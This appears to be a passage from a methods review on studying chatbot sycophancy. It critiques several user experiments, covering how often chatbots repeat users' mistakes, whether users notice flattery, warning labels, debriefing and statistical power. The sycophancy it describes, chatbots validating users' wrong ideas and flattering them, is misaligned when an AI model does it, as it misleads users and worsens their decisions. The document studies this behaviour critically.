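*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) measures how much a chatbot agrees with users' mistakes. Its 60 participants ranked items by usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. Where GPT-4o had not stated its own ranking outright, a second model extracted one from the conversation, and the researchers checked a random 10% of the conversations by hand. They then calculated the share of each participant's wrong items (those not on the experts' list) that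 the chatbot had repeated. If someone included two wrong items and the chatbot recommended one of them, the share was 50%.

Initial rankings contained 2.21 wrong items on average, and each additional wrong item predicted about 0.26 more wrong items in the chatbot's advice. People also did worse when the chatbot repeated more of their mistakes. Their predicted final score, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.092 lower when it repeated all of them than when it repeated none.

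Some of this may not be sycophancy, because the participant and GPT-4o may independently choose the same tempting item. Researchers could check by asking the model for a ranking without showing it the participant's, then counting only the mistakes it adds after seeing the participant's ranking. Everyone used the same model, so the study does not compare levels of sycophancy, but a within-subjects experiment could calculate the share for each chatbot.

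The result can depend on what counts as repetition. Participants received training between the second and third tasks, either in general prompting or in how to prompt against sycophancy. The training against sycophancy did not significantly change how often the chatbot repeated wrong items (*p* = .712), but it reduced how often the chatbot put them in the same position as the participant had (*p* = .010).

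### Choosing among advisers

Researchers can also ask people which adviser they would use. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people compare three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. A questionnaire first measured which values mattered most to each participant. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the advisers answered the party dilemma as follows:

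| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reason | Go to the party | It shows that you care | 31% |
| Matches decision only | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Matches reason only | Stay at home | Friendship lasts longer if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

Participants chose the adviser that matched only their reasons significantly more often than either other adviser. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like hearing an alternative grounded in their own values. If so, people do not always prefer the adviser that agrees with them most.

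However, two of the three advisers made the same recommendation, so the people who wanted that option were split between them. Suppose people ignored the reasons entirely, 60% wanted the option their values favoured, and these people chose evenly between the two advisers recommending it. The shares would be 30%, 30% and 40%, almost exactly the actual result. The researchers had written replies for a fourth adviser, which recommended the other option for the other reason. Including it would have let them separate the two explanations.

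Participants then chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say, and could refuse them all. On the same six tasks, they refused in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted and in 38% when it would act for them. When participants did choose an adviser, they no longer preferred the one that matched only their reasons, and its lead over the one that matched both fell by 12.9 percentage points (*p* = .001).

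For their tests, Park and colleagues calculated each person's share of choices for each adviser and took the differences within each person. They then compared the average difference with the averages they got after randomly reversing the signs of those differences many times. The same method would work for each person's share of time spent over-relying, even in an experiment as small as the debugging one.

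Adviser choice requires no coding, but it measures willingness to ask for advice or hand over a task, and people may consult an adviser without following its advice. The dilemmas had no correct answer, so a choice could not count as over-reliance. All the tasks were hypothetical. Park and colleagues inferred from the questionnaire which option each participant favoured. Some participants may have preferred the other option, in which case the adviser that seemed to challenge them was agreeing with them. Asking participants which option they preferred before showing them the replies would reveal how often this happened.

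## Measuring whether users notice sycophancy and what they prefer

Researchers can observe whether participants rely on a chatbot, but they have to ask participants what they noticed about it. If researchers ask the obvious question, whether the chatbot was too agreeable, participants learn what to look for.

### Asking without suggesting the answer

The questions should therefore go from general to specific:

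| When | Example question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| After each round | How helpful, reliable and enjoyable was this chatbot? | First impressions |
| After the last round | Which chatbot would you rather use again? | Preference |
| Next | How did working with the two chatbots compare? | Differences that people mention unprompted |
| Next | What do you think this study was about? | Whether they guessed the purpose |
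| Next | Which chatbot agreed with you more? Which wrote longer replies? | Differences that people recognise when asked |
| At the end | No question: the researcher explains the experiment | |

Participants have to rate agreement and flattery after the last round, a rule Bo and colleagues mostly followed. The eight statements their participants rated earlier covered confidence in one's own ideas, alternative ideas, learning, helpfulness, reliability, enjoyment, improvement of the program and engagement. However, "The chatbot helped me consider alternative ideas" nearly describes what the sycophantic chatbot failed to do, and may have given some people a hint about what was being tested.

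Detailed questions can also change the opinions people report afterwards. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026), 14 programmers completed one task with a planning tool called Aporia and another with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent. After each task, they rated their confidence that the program did what they intended, answered detailed questions about it, and rated their confidence again. The two ratings correlated at 0.70 for Aporia but 0.26 for Claude Code, and seven people voiced doubts about their Claude Code designs while answering. The sample is very small, but the result is a good reason to record users' preferences before asking them to analyse the chatbots.

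The open question should let participants answer that the chatbots were the same. Some people will still report differences between identical chatbots, because a language model's replies vary. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by having pilot participants use the same chatbot in both rounds.

The direct questions should describe behaviour and avoid the word "sycophancy", because Ye and colleagues found that even researchers use it inconsistently. A question about something irrelevant, such as the length of the replies, helps disguise the purpose. If participants are asked which chatbot was more agreeable, about half would be right by guessing. With 24 participants, at least 18 would need to be right for the result to differ significantly from chance.

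### Labels and advance information

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which condition they are in. Bo and colleagues did not tell participants that the chatbots differed. Conlon and Schwardmann told theirs that chatbots might differ in conversational style, but not that sycophancy was the difference. They had to reveal this much because they later asked people whether they wanted the same chatbot again or a different one. However, people who expect a difference are more likely to look for one.

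Labels should be equally uninformative. Kasibatla and colleagues renamed their tools Assistant-1 and Assistant-2 to reduce bias, but Aporia was always Assistant-1, which would favour it if people take "1" to mean the main or better version. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this in Study 5 by matching the labels at random.

The interviewer should not know which chatbot came first either. In the debugging experiment, the researcher who ran the sessions had also designed the chatbots, and an interviewer who knows the order can easily show more interest in some answers than in others. Having participants write down their answer to the open question before the interview would reduce this risk.

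Participants still need enough information to give meaningful consent. A researcher can tell them that the study compares how chatbots respond, that some replies may be wrong or one-sided, and that they will get a full explanation afterward.

### What participants in the debugging experiment noticed

In the interviews, 7 of the 24 participants described a difference related to sycophancy. Three mentioned agreeableness, two said one chatbot reinforced their ideas, and two said it offered few alternatives. Another five noticed other differences, in depth of explanation (three), formatting (one) or tone (one). The remaining 12 said they noticed no difference.

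Bo and colleagues combine the last two groups to report that 71% of participants did not notice the sycophancy. In their introduction, they write that 71% detected no differences between the chatbots, but only half of the participants reported no differences. In this study 29% noticed the sycophancy, but the sample was so small that the share among similar students could be anywhere between 15% and 49%.

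The categories are also less distinct than they appear from the numbers. Participant P23 counts as having noticed only tone, yet said that the low-sycophancy chatbot "focuses more on the truth and reality". Another coder might have put that answer in the first group.

P10 noticed that the high-sycophancy chatbot offered no alternatives but, like many participants, blamed their own prompting. By elimination, P10 must be among the 12 who reported no difference, so at least one of the 12 saw a symptom of sycophancy and misread its cause. Researchers can code first whether a person noticed the behaviour and then how they explained it.

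Familiarity with sycophancy seems to have helped participants little in noticing it. When the interviewer asked about chatbots in everyday life, 12 participants described overly agreeable ones. Four of these 12 had identified sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other 12. P13 said that agreement from a chatbot was a reason for caution, but had not identified the sycophancy. Bo and colleagues also found that neither frequent chatbot use nor knowledge of machine learning predicted who noticed it.

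### Why similar ratings do not show equal perception

Ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the chatbots, but participants rated the low-sycophancy chatbot higher for helping them consider alternatives (*p* = .02). They also reported more improvement in the program and more engagement in the task when using it (both *p* = .04).

The first two of these results suggest that people perceived more than they said in the interviews, since the low-sycophancy chatbot did offer more alternatives and programs did improve more with it. But the evidence is weak, because the *p*-values appear to be uncorrected, and none of the three results would remain significant under the correction Bo and colleagues used for the belief quiz. Judging by the test statistic, the engagement result also seems to rest on only about ten people, because the rest gave both chatbots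 the same score.

People may have found one chatbot more helpful than the other even though their ratings did not differ significantly. If the difference between each person's two helpfulness ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the average difference across 24 people has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Even if the two averages were identical, the data could not rule out a real difference of half a point in either direction. To show that the ratings are equal, researchers would need to set in advance the largest difference they would count as equal, as they would to show that two chatbots behave alike.

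Equal helpfulness ratings would not show that people failed to notice sycophancy, because someone might find one chatbot too agreeable and the other too fussy and give both a five. None of the eight statements was about whether the chatbot agreed too readily.

### Why readers notice more than users

People who read other people's conversations have no trouble telling sycophantic chatbots from challenging ones. Rehani and colleagues developed the Social Sycophancy Scale by reducing 30 candidate statements to eight, which readers rate from 1 to 5:

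| Part of the scale | What the statements describe |
|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's viewpoint; disagreeing with the user's points (reversed); questioning the user's assumptions (reversed) |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery; eagerness to please; trying to get into the user's good graces |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation; excitement about engaging with the user |

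In the second study, 291 people each read one conversation about a moral or personal topic. They gave sycophantic chatbots an average score of 4.09 and challenging ones 2.70, a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random reader of a sycophantic conversation would give a higher score than a random reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time. Scores differed most on agreement (*d* = 2.17), followed by obsequiousness (1.85) and excitement (0.46). The third study, with new readers and conversations, found a smaller but still very large overall difference of 1.57 standard deviations.

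The contrast with 7 out of 24 is striking, but the two experiments differ in several ways that could explain it.

**Task load.** Readers only had to judge the conversation, while the students were trying to fix a program under a time limit. P3 said that when you are "so stuck in your head", you keep following the same path without noticing.

Users may find sycophancy harder to notice when it is subtle. Rehani and colleagues compared a chatbot told to agree and flatter with one told to challenge the user, whereas the two chatbots in the debugging study were both friendly and differed mainly when the user was wrong. A novice cannot easily tell unwarranted agreement from deserved agreement, and participant P9 said that bad information is easy to spot only in a field one knows well. Omissions are also hard to see. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies about a conflict were less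 likely to mention the other person or their perspective, and a user absorbed in their own side may not notice this.

Readers rated statements about flattery and disagreement, so they knew what to look for, while the students had to think of sycophancy themselves. A reader can also correctly report that a chatbot never disagreed but not realise that it should have.

Subtlety cannot be the whole explanation, because the machine-learning expert who checked the debugging chatbots usually found the high-sycophancy reply to a mistaken question more validating. But the expert had the relevant knowledge, was asked directly and saw both replies side by side. Users can also recognize sycophancy in their own conversations. In the moral-dilemma experiment, Ryu and colleagues asked about it directly, and participants rated the actively sycophantic chatbot far higher for support than the neutral one.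 The direct wording probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments, although the moral-dilemma experiment also used a more obvious form of sycophancy.

A follow-up could test this with the existing debugging transcripts. New students with similar knowledge would read both of a participant's conversations. Half would then answer the open question, and the other half would rate specific statements. If those answering the open question also rarely mentioned sycophancy, the question's wording would matter more than task load. If they mentioned it much more often than the original participants did, task load would be the better explanation.

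Flattery may be easier to notice than agreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of sycophancy and found that flattering opening lines irritated many users, who thought the lines made conversations less efficient and the chatbot less credible. But people who have never noticed sycophancy are unlikely to join such discussions, so the analysis cannot show how many users notice it.

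### Whether noticing protects people

Two participants in the debugging experiment show that users can recognise sycophancy without resisting it. P5 and P6 both over-relied on the high-sycophancy chatbot, and both could describe its behaviour in the interview. P6 said it "just said my thoughts are right". However, they may have recognised this only afterwards, once they had another chatbot for comparison.

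Comparing the seven participants who noticed the sycophancy with the 17 who did not would not show whether awareness helps, because some people may notice sycophancy only because the advice failed. Researchers could test this better by making a randomly chosen half of the participants more aware of sycophancy.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran such a test with 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict from their life with a sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The basic banner identified the chatbot as AI, the second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

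The basic banner had no detectable effect. The table shows the effects of the other two in standard deviations, relative to no label:

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
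| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The warnings did not change how much people felt understood, validated and cared for. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may affect people through these feelings, which a warning does not change. They also suggest that people may think a warning applies to others but not to themselves.

The data do not fully support the title's claim that warnings do not shift influence. The estimated effects on feeling in the right are nearly as large as those on objectivity, although only the effects on objectivity are significant. The researchers also decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For feeling in the right, the intervals extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so the result is inconclusive. Of the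 four results for the two explicit warnings in the last two rows, only the harm warning's effect on willingness to repair the relationship meets this standard.

The warnings may also have made few people aware of the sycophancy. Suppose that sycophancy makes people feel more in the right by 0.6 standard deviations, that a banner makes one person in five aware of it, and that awareness halves the effect for them. The average change would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06 standard deviations, which this experiment could easily miss even though awareness was quite protective. Researchers could measure how many participants understood the warning by asking them afterwards whether the chatbot would have supported them whatever they had done.

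Every participant used the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment could not measure what share of sycophancy's effect a warning removes. A within-subjects experiment could measure this by giving each person a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, showing a warning to a random half of the participants in both rounds, and comparing the average *D* in the two halves. If warnings protect people, the difference between the chatbots should be smaller in the warned half. If the warning only makes people distrust chatbots in general, it may lower reliance on both chatbots equally, including reliance on good advice.

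### Debriefing

Researchers who give participants misleading advice have to undo the harm afterwards as far as they can. At the end of the warning experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues told everyone that they had instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, and that its approval was not a judgement of the participant's behaviour. Without this explanation, someone might decide not to apologise to a friend because of approval that came from an instruction in a system prompt.

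But if a warning during the conversation has little effect on people's judgement, revealing the manipulation afterwards may not correct it either. The debriefing should therefore also address the problem that the participant discussed with the chatbot. Otherwise Nadia, the invented participant from the debugging experiment, would go home believing that the wine model was overfit. She needs to see the planted errors, the correct fixes and why her diagnosis was wrong, preferably with her transcript at hand. For a personal conflict, the researcher can present the considerations the chatbot left out and invite the participant to think about the other person's view. Repeating a few of the original questions afterwards would show whether the debriefing had worked.

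A full debriefing can compromise later sessions if participants know one another. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from one university course and partly through earlier participants. In such a case, if the ethics board agrees, the researcher can correct the technical mistakes at the end of each session and explain the sycophancy after the last session. People who have discussed a real conflict should get the full explanation immediately, since they may act on the chatbot's advice that evening.

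### Which chatbot people prefer

In Study 5 of Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of the 500 participants chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three. The published test implies that about 25% chose the neutral chatbot and 20% the challenging one, so nearly half of the participants preferred a chatbot that did not simply take their side. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than those who chose the challenging one to call their choice the easiest to talk to, and less likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

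Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred less sycophancy. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was not quite significant. The underlying model mattered more than the level of sycophancy. People rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points and were over five percentage points more likely to want it again.

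Other experiments have produced both patterns:

| Experiment | Topic | Compared with | Reaction to the more sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, Study 5 | Personal situation | Neutral and challenging chatbots | Most popular choice |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflict | A chatbot that condemned the user's conduct | More trust, higher rated quality, more willingness to return |
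| Naveed and Fain | Policy discussion | An objective chatbot | More respectful and satisfying |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy discussion | An ordinary chatbot | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | An ordinary chatbot | Slightly less useful and enjoyable |
| Bo and colleagues | Debugging | A chatbot that corrected mistakes | No significant difference in helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment |

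The results disagree largely because the comparison chatbots differed. In the first three rows, the alternative was less agreeable than an ordinary assistant, and people liked it less. In the next two, the alternative was an ordinary assistant, which already agrees a good deal, and people did not like a more sycophantic version any better. People may want roughly the amount of validation that current assistants provide, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. Study 5 does not contradict this, because Ibrahim and colleagues removed the validation from the neutral chatbot and did not include an unmodified one.

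What users prefer probably also depends on the topic. People may want to feel understood when they describe a personal problem, but they want the right figure when they can earn money by estimating a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants asked for a chatbot more often in complex tasks and in tasks with a right answer, and less often in moral ones, which suggests that they mainly wanted information. The debugging result also fits this, since the chatbot that corrected people was no less popular in that task.

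The incentives differed in two ways. In most of the economic tasks, a better decision could earn more money, which gave people a reason to value useful advice. The choice of chatbot also had slight consequences, because Conlon and Schwardmann carried it out for 1% of participants, whereas Study 5 only asked people which chatbot they would most want to continue with. These consequences are unlikely to explain the different results, since the ratings of usefulness and enjoyment had none and still favored the same chatbot as the choice.

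"More sycophantic" can also mean different things to users. Readers in the studies by Rehani and colleagues were less willing to use chatbots they found obsequious (correlations of −0.18 and −0.23) and more willing to use those they found excited (0.29 and 0.32). Uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to willingness. These are correlations among people who only read the conversations, but they suggest that prompting a chatbot to flatter users could make it less popular, while prompting it to be enthusiastic could make it more popular.

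Users' approval of a chatbot is a poor guide to its accuracy. Naveed and Fain tested their chatbots on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants gave the baseline and strongly sycophantic versions similar ratings for respect, trust and satisfaction, but they were discussing policy opinions with them, and such discussions seldom show how easily a chatbot abandons a correct answer.

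To separate the effect of the topic from the effect of comparing chatbots, a researcher could have each participant try an ordinary chatbot, a less sycophantic one and a more sycophantic one. Half of the participants would discuss a personal problem and the rest a practical one. Everyone would then choose a chatbot for a final conversation about a new problem of the same kind, and would have that conversation so that their choice had a consequence.

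## Setting the sample size and analysing repeated measurements

Researchers usually choose a sample size by its power, the chance of a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. By convention they aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the calculations below use these values.

### Why pairing saves participants

Suppose scores have the same standard deviation *σ* with each chatbot, and a person's two scores correlate at *r*. The variance of the difference between them is

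*σ*² + *σ*² − 2*rσ*² = 2*σ*²(1 − *r*).

The usual effect size *d* divides the average difference by *σ*. The standardised paired difference, *dz*, divides it by the standard deviation of the differences instead, so

*dz* = *d* / √(2(1 − *r*)).

If students who do well with one chatbot also do well with the other, *r* is high and subtracting one score from the other removes most of the variation between students. Lakens (2016) simulates this with IQ scores that have a standard deviation of 15. The differences have a standard deviation of 21 when the two scores are uncorrelated and 2 when they correlate at 0.99.

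For *d* = 0.5, the designs compare as follows. The tutorial *Repeated Measures ANOVA* works through the last two rows.

| Design | *dz* | People | Rounds to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-subjects | | 128 | 128 |
| Within-subjects, *r* = 0 | 0.35 | 65 | 130 |
| Within-subjects, *r* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 34 | 68 |
| Within-subjects, *r* = 0.7 | 0.65 | 21 | 42 |

Multiplying the between-subjects total by (1 − *r*)/2 gives roughly the number of people needed. At *r* = 0, pairing halves the number of people only because each person does two rounds, so the total number of rounds stays the same.

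Researchers can easily enter the wrong effect size in a power calculator. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* gives reaction times for ten people whose average difference between two conditions was 17 milliseconds. Dividing that average by the standard deviation of the differences (17.7) gives *dz* = 0.96, while dividing it by the standard deviation of the reaction times themselves (about 55) gives *d* = 0.31. A calculator for paired tests would give a sample size of about 11 people with the first figure and 84 with the second.

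Lakens recommends publishing *r*. Researchers seldom do, but readers can sometimes calculate it from other reported results. In the debugging experiment, the published standard deviations of the improvement scores and the paired test imply *r* = 0.29. Pairing therefore reduced the number of participants needed by less than a planner who assumed 0.5 or 0.7 would expect, perhaps because each student worked on two different programs.

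A small pilot can't estimate the correlation precisely. If ten people's scores correlate at 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for *r* runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so it is safer to plan for a low correlation. At *r* = 0.3, detecting an effect of *d* = 0.5 requires 46 people.

### What 24 participants can detect

Bo and colleagues chose their sample size with the program G*Power, assuming *dz* = 0.6. A close approximation for a paired *t*-test is

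*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)²/*dz*² + 2 = 7.84/0.36 + 2 ≈ 24.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The extra two people allow for having to estimate the standard deviation.

Bo and colleagues call 0.6 a medium effect, but the conventional medium value is 0.5, and detecting an effect of that size requires 34 people. Neither value measures how large an effect of sycophancy must be to matter. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, advises against using such benchmarks and suspects that people often choose "medium" because G*Power offers it by default. He suggests starting from the smallest effect of practical or theoretical interest.

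| True *dz* | Power with 24 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 34 |
| 0.4 | 47% | 52 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 199 |

With 24 people, a paired difference is significant only if the observed *dz* is at least 0.42. If the true value is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction will therefore exaggerate it by at least 40%. This is a reason to expect a smaller effect when repeating a small experiment that found a significant one.

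The calculation covers one comparison between two chatbots. It doesn't cover interactions, where the effect of sycophancy differs between groups of people. Fifteen of the 24 students used chatbots daily and nine used them less often. Comparing the effect between these groups has a standard error about twice that of the overall effect, so the effect would have to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations to give 80% power. Detecting a difference of 0.6 would take about 95 people, divided in the same proportions. Differential carryover is even harder to detect, as shown by the ordering example, which had 900 participants.

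### Power calculated after the results

Ryu and colleagues calculated power after their experiment, using the effects they had observed:

| Outcome | *p*-value | Post-hoc power |
|---|---|---|
| Liberalism | < .001 | .995 |
| Dogmatism | .002 | .902 |
| Fact resistance | .003 | .884 |
| Responsibility | .051 | .574 |

Post-hoc power falls as the *p*-value rises because both come from the same test statistic, so, as Lakens explains, it adds no information to the *p*-value. Calling the responsibility test "underpowered" because its post-hoc power is low only repeats that its result wasn't significant. It doesn't help the reader decide whether sycophancy has no effect on responsibility or the experiment was too small to detect one.

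Ryu and colleagues also report a sensitivity analysis, which is more useful because it shows what effect the sample could detect, regardless of the study's results. With 31 people, they could detect *f* ≥ 0.33 with 80% power, where *f* is the standard deviation of the condition averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the two sycophantic chatbots had the same effect and the neutral one differed from them by *d* standard deviations, then *f* = 0.47*d*, so an *f* of 0.33 corresponds to a difference of 0.7 standard deviations.

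The published figure matches a calculation that assumes no correlation between a person's scores. If that correlation were *r* = 0.5, the same sample could detect *f* = 0.23, or a gap of about half a standard deviation. The experiment was therefore probably somewhat more sensitive than Ryu and colleagues suggest, though still unable to detect small effects reliably.

The threshold and the reported results are comparable only if they use the same definition of *f*. Statistical software often calculates *f* from partial eta squared, which already includes the benefit of correlated scores. *Repeated Measures ANOVA* shows one example in which *f* is 0.25 by the definition used for the threshold and 0.70 when calculated from partial eta squared. Calculated the second way, the responsibility result has *f* = 0.32, which is below the threshold of about 0.41 on that scale. It seems almost large enough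 to detect only when compared with the unconverted threshold.

The sensitivity figure is for the overall test of three chatbots. A comparison of just the active and passive chatbots with 31 people has 80% power only if *dz* is at least 0.52, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. The study found no significant difference between these two chatbots, but it could have missed a moderate one.

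### From a paired test to a mixed model

The simplest analysis calculates *D*ᵢ for each person and divides the average by its standard error:

*t* = average *D* / (*s* / √*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* points out that this paired *t*-test is the same as testing whether the average difference is zero. Dividing *t* by √*n* gives *dz*, so the performance result in the debugging experiment, *t* = 3.38 in absolute terms, corresponds to *dz* = 0.69.

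A paired test treats practice as noise. In the ordering example, the 10-point gain from practice raises the standard deviation of *D* from 25 to √(25² + 10²) = 27. A regression can estimate the practice effect and remove it:

*Y*ᵢⱼ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*S*ᵢⱼ + *β*₂*P*ⱼ + *β*₃*S*ᵢⱼ*P*ⱼ + *β*₄*T*ᵢⱼ + *β*₅*B*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Y*ᵢⱼ | Person *i*'s score after the conversation in round *j* |
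| *S*ᵢⱼ | Chatbot: ½ for high sycophancy, −½ for low |
| *P*ⱼ | Position: −½ for the first round, ½ for the second |
| *S*ᵢⱼ*P*ⱼ | Chatbot-by-position term: whether the effect of sycophancy changes between rounds |
| *T*ᵢⱼ | Task: ½ for the income program, −½ for the wine program |
| *B*ᵢⱼ | Baseline score, from before that round's conversation |
| *u*ᵢ | Person term: how far this person's scores tend to lie above or below the average |
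| *e*ᵢⱼ | Whatever remains unexplained |

This is a mixed model because it combines fixed effects, the *β*s, with a random effect, *u*ᵢ. The model estimates how much people differ from one another and uses that estimate to account for the correlation between each person's scores.

If the researcher codes the position term as −½ and ½, *β*₁ is the average effect over both rounds, but coding it as 0 and 1 makes *β*₁ the effect in the first round alone, which is a comparison between different people. In the ordering example with 24 participants, this would double the standard error of *β*₁ from about 5 points to 10. A researcher who added the chatbot-by-position term with this coding might find that the effect was no longer significant and wrongly blame carryover.

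With two chatbots and two rounds, *β*₃ estimates differential carryover. In the same example, the estimate would be 8 points with a standard error of nearly 18. It is worth reporting with its confidence interval, but the researcher shouldn't use its *p*-value to decide whether to keep the second round.

Including the baseline score in the regression makes the comparison more precise by accounting for what people already believed. Subtracting it from the final score instead would assume that someone who starts 10 points higher also ends 10 points higher. In the debugging experiment, such a person ended an estimated 5.7 points higher, so it was right to use a regression that doesn't make this assumption.

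The model assumes that sycophancy affects everyone equally, apart from random noise. One score per person with each chatbot isn't enough to tell whether some people are more susceptible. Testing this would require several scores per person in each condition, so that the researcher could add a second term for each person, representing the size of the effect on them.

### Reading the debugging regression

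Bo and colleagues fitted a similar model to belief scores. It left out the chatbot-by-position term but included knowledge of machine learning and an interaction between sycophancy and chatbot usage. The most important coefficients are −21.58 for sycophancy and +17.15 for the interaction.

When a model includes an interaction between sycophancy and another variable, the sycophancy coefficient is the effect of sycophancy when that variable equals zero. Bo and colleagues describe usage only as "high or low". If low usage is coded 0 and high usage 1, the effect of sycophancy is −21.58 points for low-usage participants and −21.58 + 17.15 = −4.43 points for high-usage participants. If the codes are −½ and ½, the same coefficients would give effects of −30.2 for low usage and −13.0 for high usage.

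The printed equation has no main effect of usage, which is a term for how much frequent and infrequent users differ regardless of the chatbot. Without one, the model assumes that both groups score the same with the low-sycophancy chatbot, other things being equal. Here is an invented example with 15 frequent and 9 infrequent users, in which sycophancy costs everyone exactly 15 points:

| | Low sycophancy | High sycophancy | True effect | Effect in a regression without the usage term |
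|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrequent users | 20 | 5 | −15 | −21.25 |
| Frequent users | 30 | 15 | −15 | −11.25 |

The regression compares both groups with a shared average of 26.25 for the low-sycophancy chatbot, so it estimates an interaction of 10 points that doesn't exist.

The standard errors suggest that the fitted model did include the missing usage term. In a model with both main effects and 0/1 coding, the ratio of the interaction's squared standard error to the sycophancy coefficient's squared standard error should be about the ratio of all participants to frequent users. The published errors give 8.46²/6.68² = 1.60, which matches 24/15 = 1.60. An ordinary regression without the usage term would give about 1.16. Most likely, "high" meant daily use and −21.58 is the estimated effect for the nine people who used chatbots less often.

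For the 15 daily users, the same reasoning gives a 95% confidence interval of about −15 to 6 points. Averaged over all 24 people, the effect is about −11, with an interval of roughly −19 to −3. Sycophancy still appears harmful on average, but the effect is half the size of the headline coefficient.

Bo and colleagues call their model mixed-effects, but the printed equation has no person term. Omitting this term usually makes standard errors too large for comparisons within people, such as between chatbots, and too small for comparisons between people, such as the effect of order. Here the standard errors for order (4.06) and task (4.12) are almost the same. If the model did have a person term, the estimated consistent differences between people were evidently small after adjusting for baseline scores and knowledge.

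The printed *p*-values for the two main coefficients are also smaller than their standard errors imply:

| Term | Coefficient / standard error | Two-sided *p* implied | *p* printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −21.58/6.68 = −3.23 | about .001 | < .0001 |
| Sycophancy × usage | 17.15/8.46 = 2.03 | about .04 | < .02 |

The first is significant either way. The second is borderline, and its *p*-value would be about .05 under a *t*-distribution suited to 24 people. Nobody assigned people to use chatbots often, so even a real interaction wouldn't show that experience protects them. Daily users might also differ from the others in confidence or study habits.

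### Many decisions from each person

Conlon and Schwardmann collected 15,100 decisions from 1,510 people. The control condition accounted for 5,061 of these decisions. Each main regression compares one chatbot with the control, using about 10,000 decisions.

One version of the analysis included person and task fixed effects, which give every participant and every task a separate intercept. The person intercepts remove each participant's general tendency to choose high or low numbers, and the task intercepts remove differences between tasks in the typical answer. Person fixed effects don't require an assumption about how people's tendencies are distributed, unlike the random person term in a mixed model.

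They also clustered the standard errors by participant, which allows for any remaining similarity among a person's ten decisions. Treating the decisions as independent would be most misleading for comparisons between people. If a person's decisions correlate at 0.2, ten of them give as much information about that person's group as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 3.6 independent decisions.

The fixed effects barely changed the main result. The ordinary chatbot reduced polarisation by 0.216 standard deviations without them (standard error 0.035) and by 0.207 with them (standard error 0.036). Pairing evidently removed little noise, probably because a person's generosity to a stranger is only weakly related to how they estimate a tax bill. People differ more consistently in their ratings of enjoyment, and there the fixed effects reduced the standard error from 0.015 to 0.013. For choices, the design's main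 advantage was that each participant made ten of them.

A simple formula shows the value of repetition. Suppose each person makes *k* decisions with each chatbot, single decisions have random noise with standard deviation *σ*, and the true effect varies between people with standard deviation *ω*. Then

standard deviation of *D*ᵢ = √(*ω*² + 2*σ*²/*k*).

With *σ* = 1, *ω* = 0.3 and an average effect of 0.2, the required sample is:

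| Decisions per chatbot | Standard deviation of *D*ᵢ | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 412 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 59 |

Each extra decision per person makes the session longer and helps less than the last, because more decisions can't remove real differences in how people respond. With two chatbots, 59 people making ten decisions per chatbot gives 1,180 decisions in total, compared with 900 from 150 people making three per chatbot.

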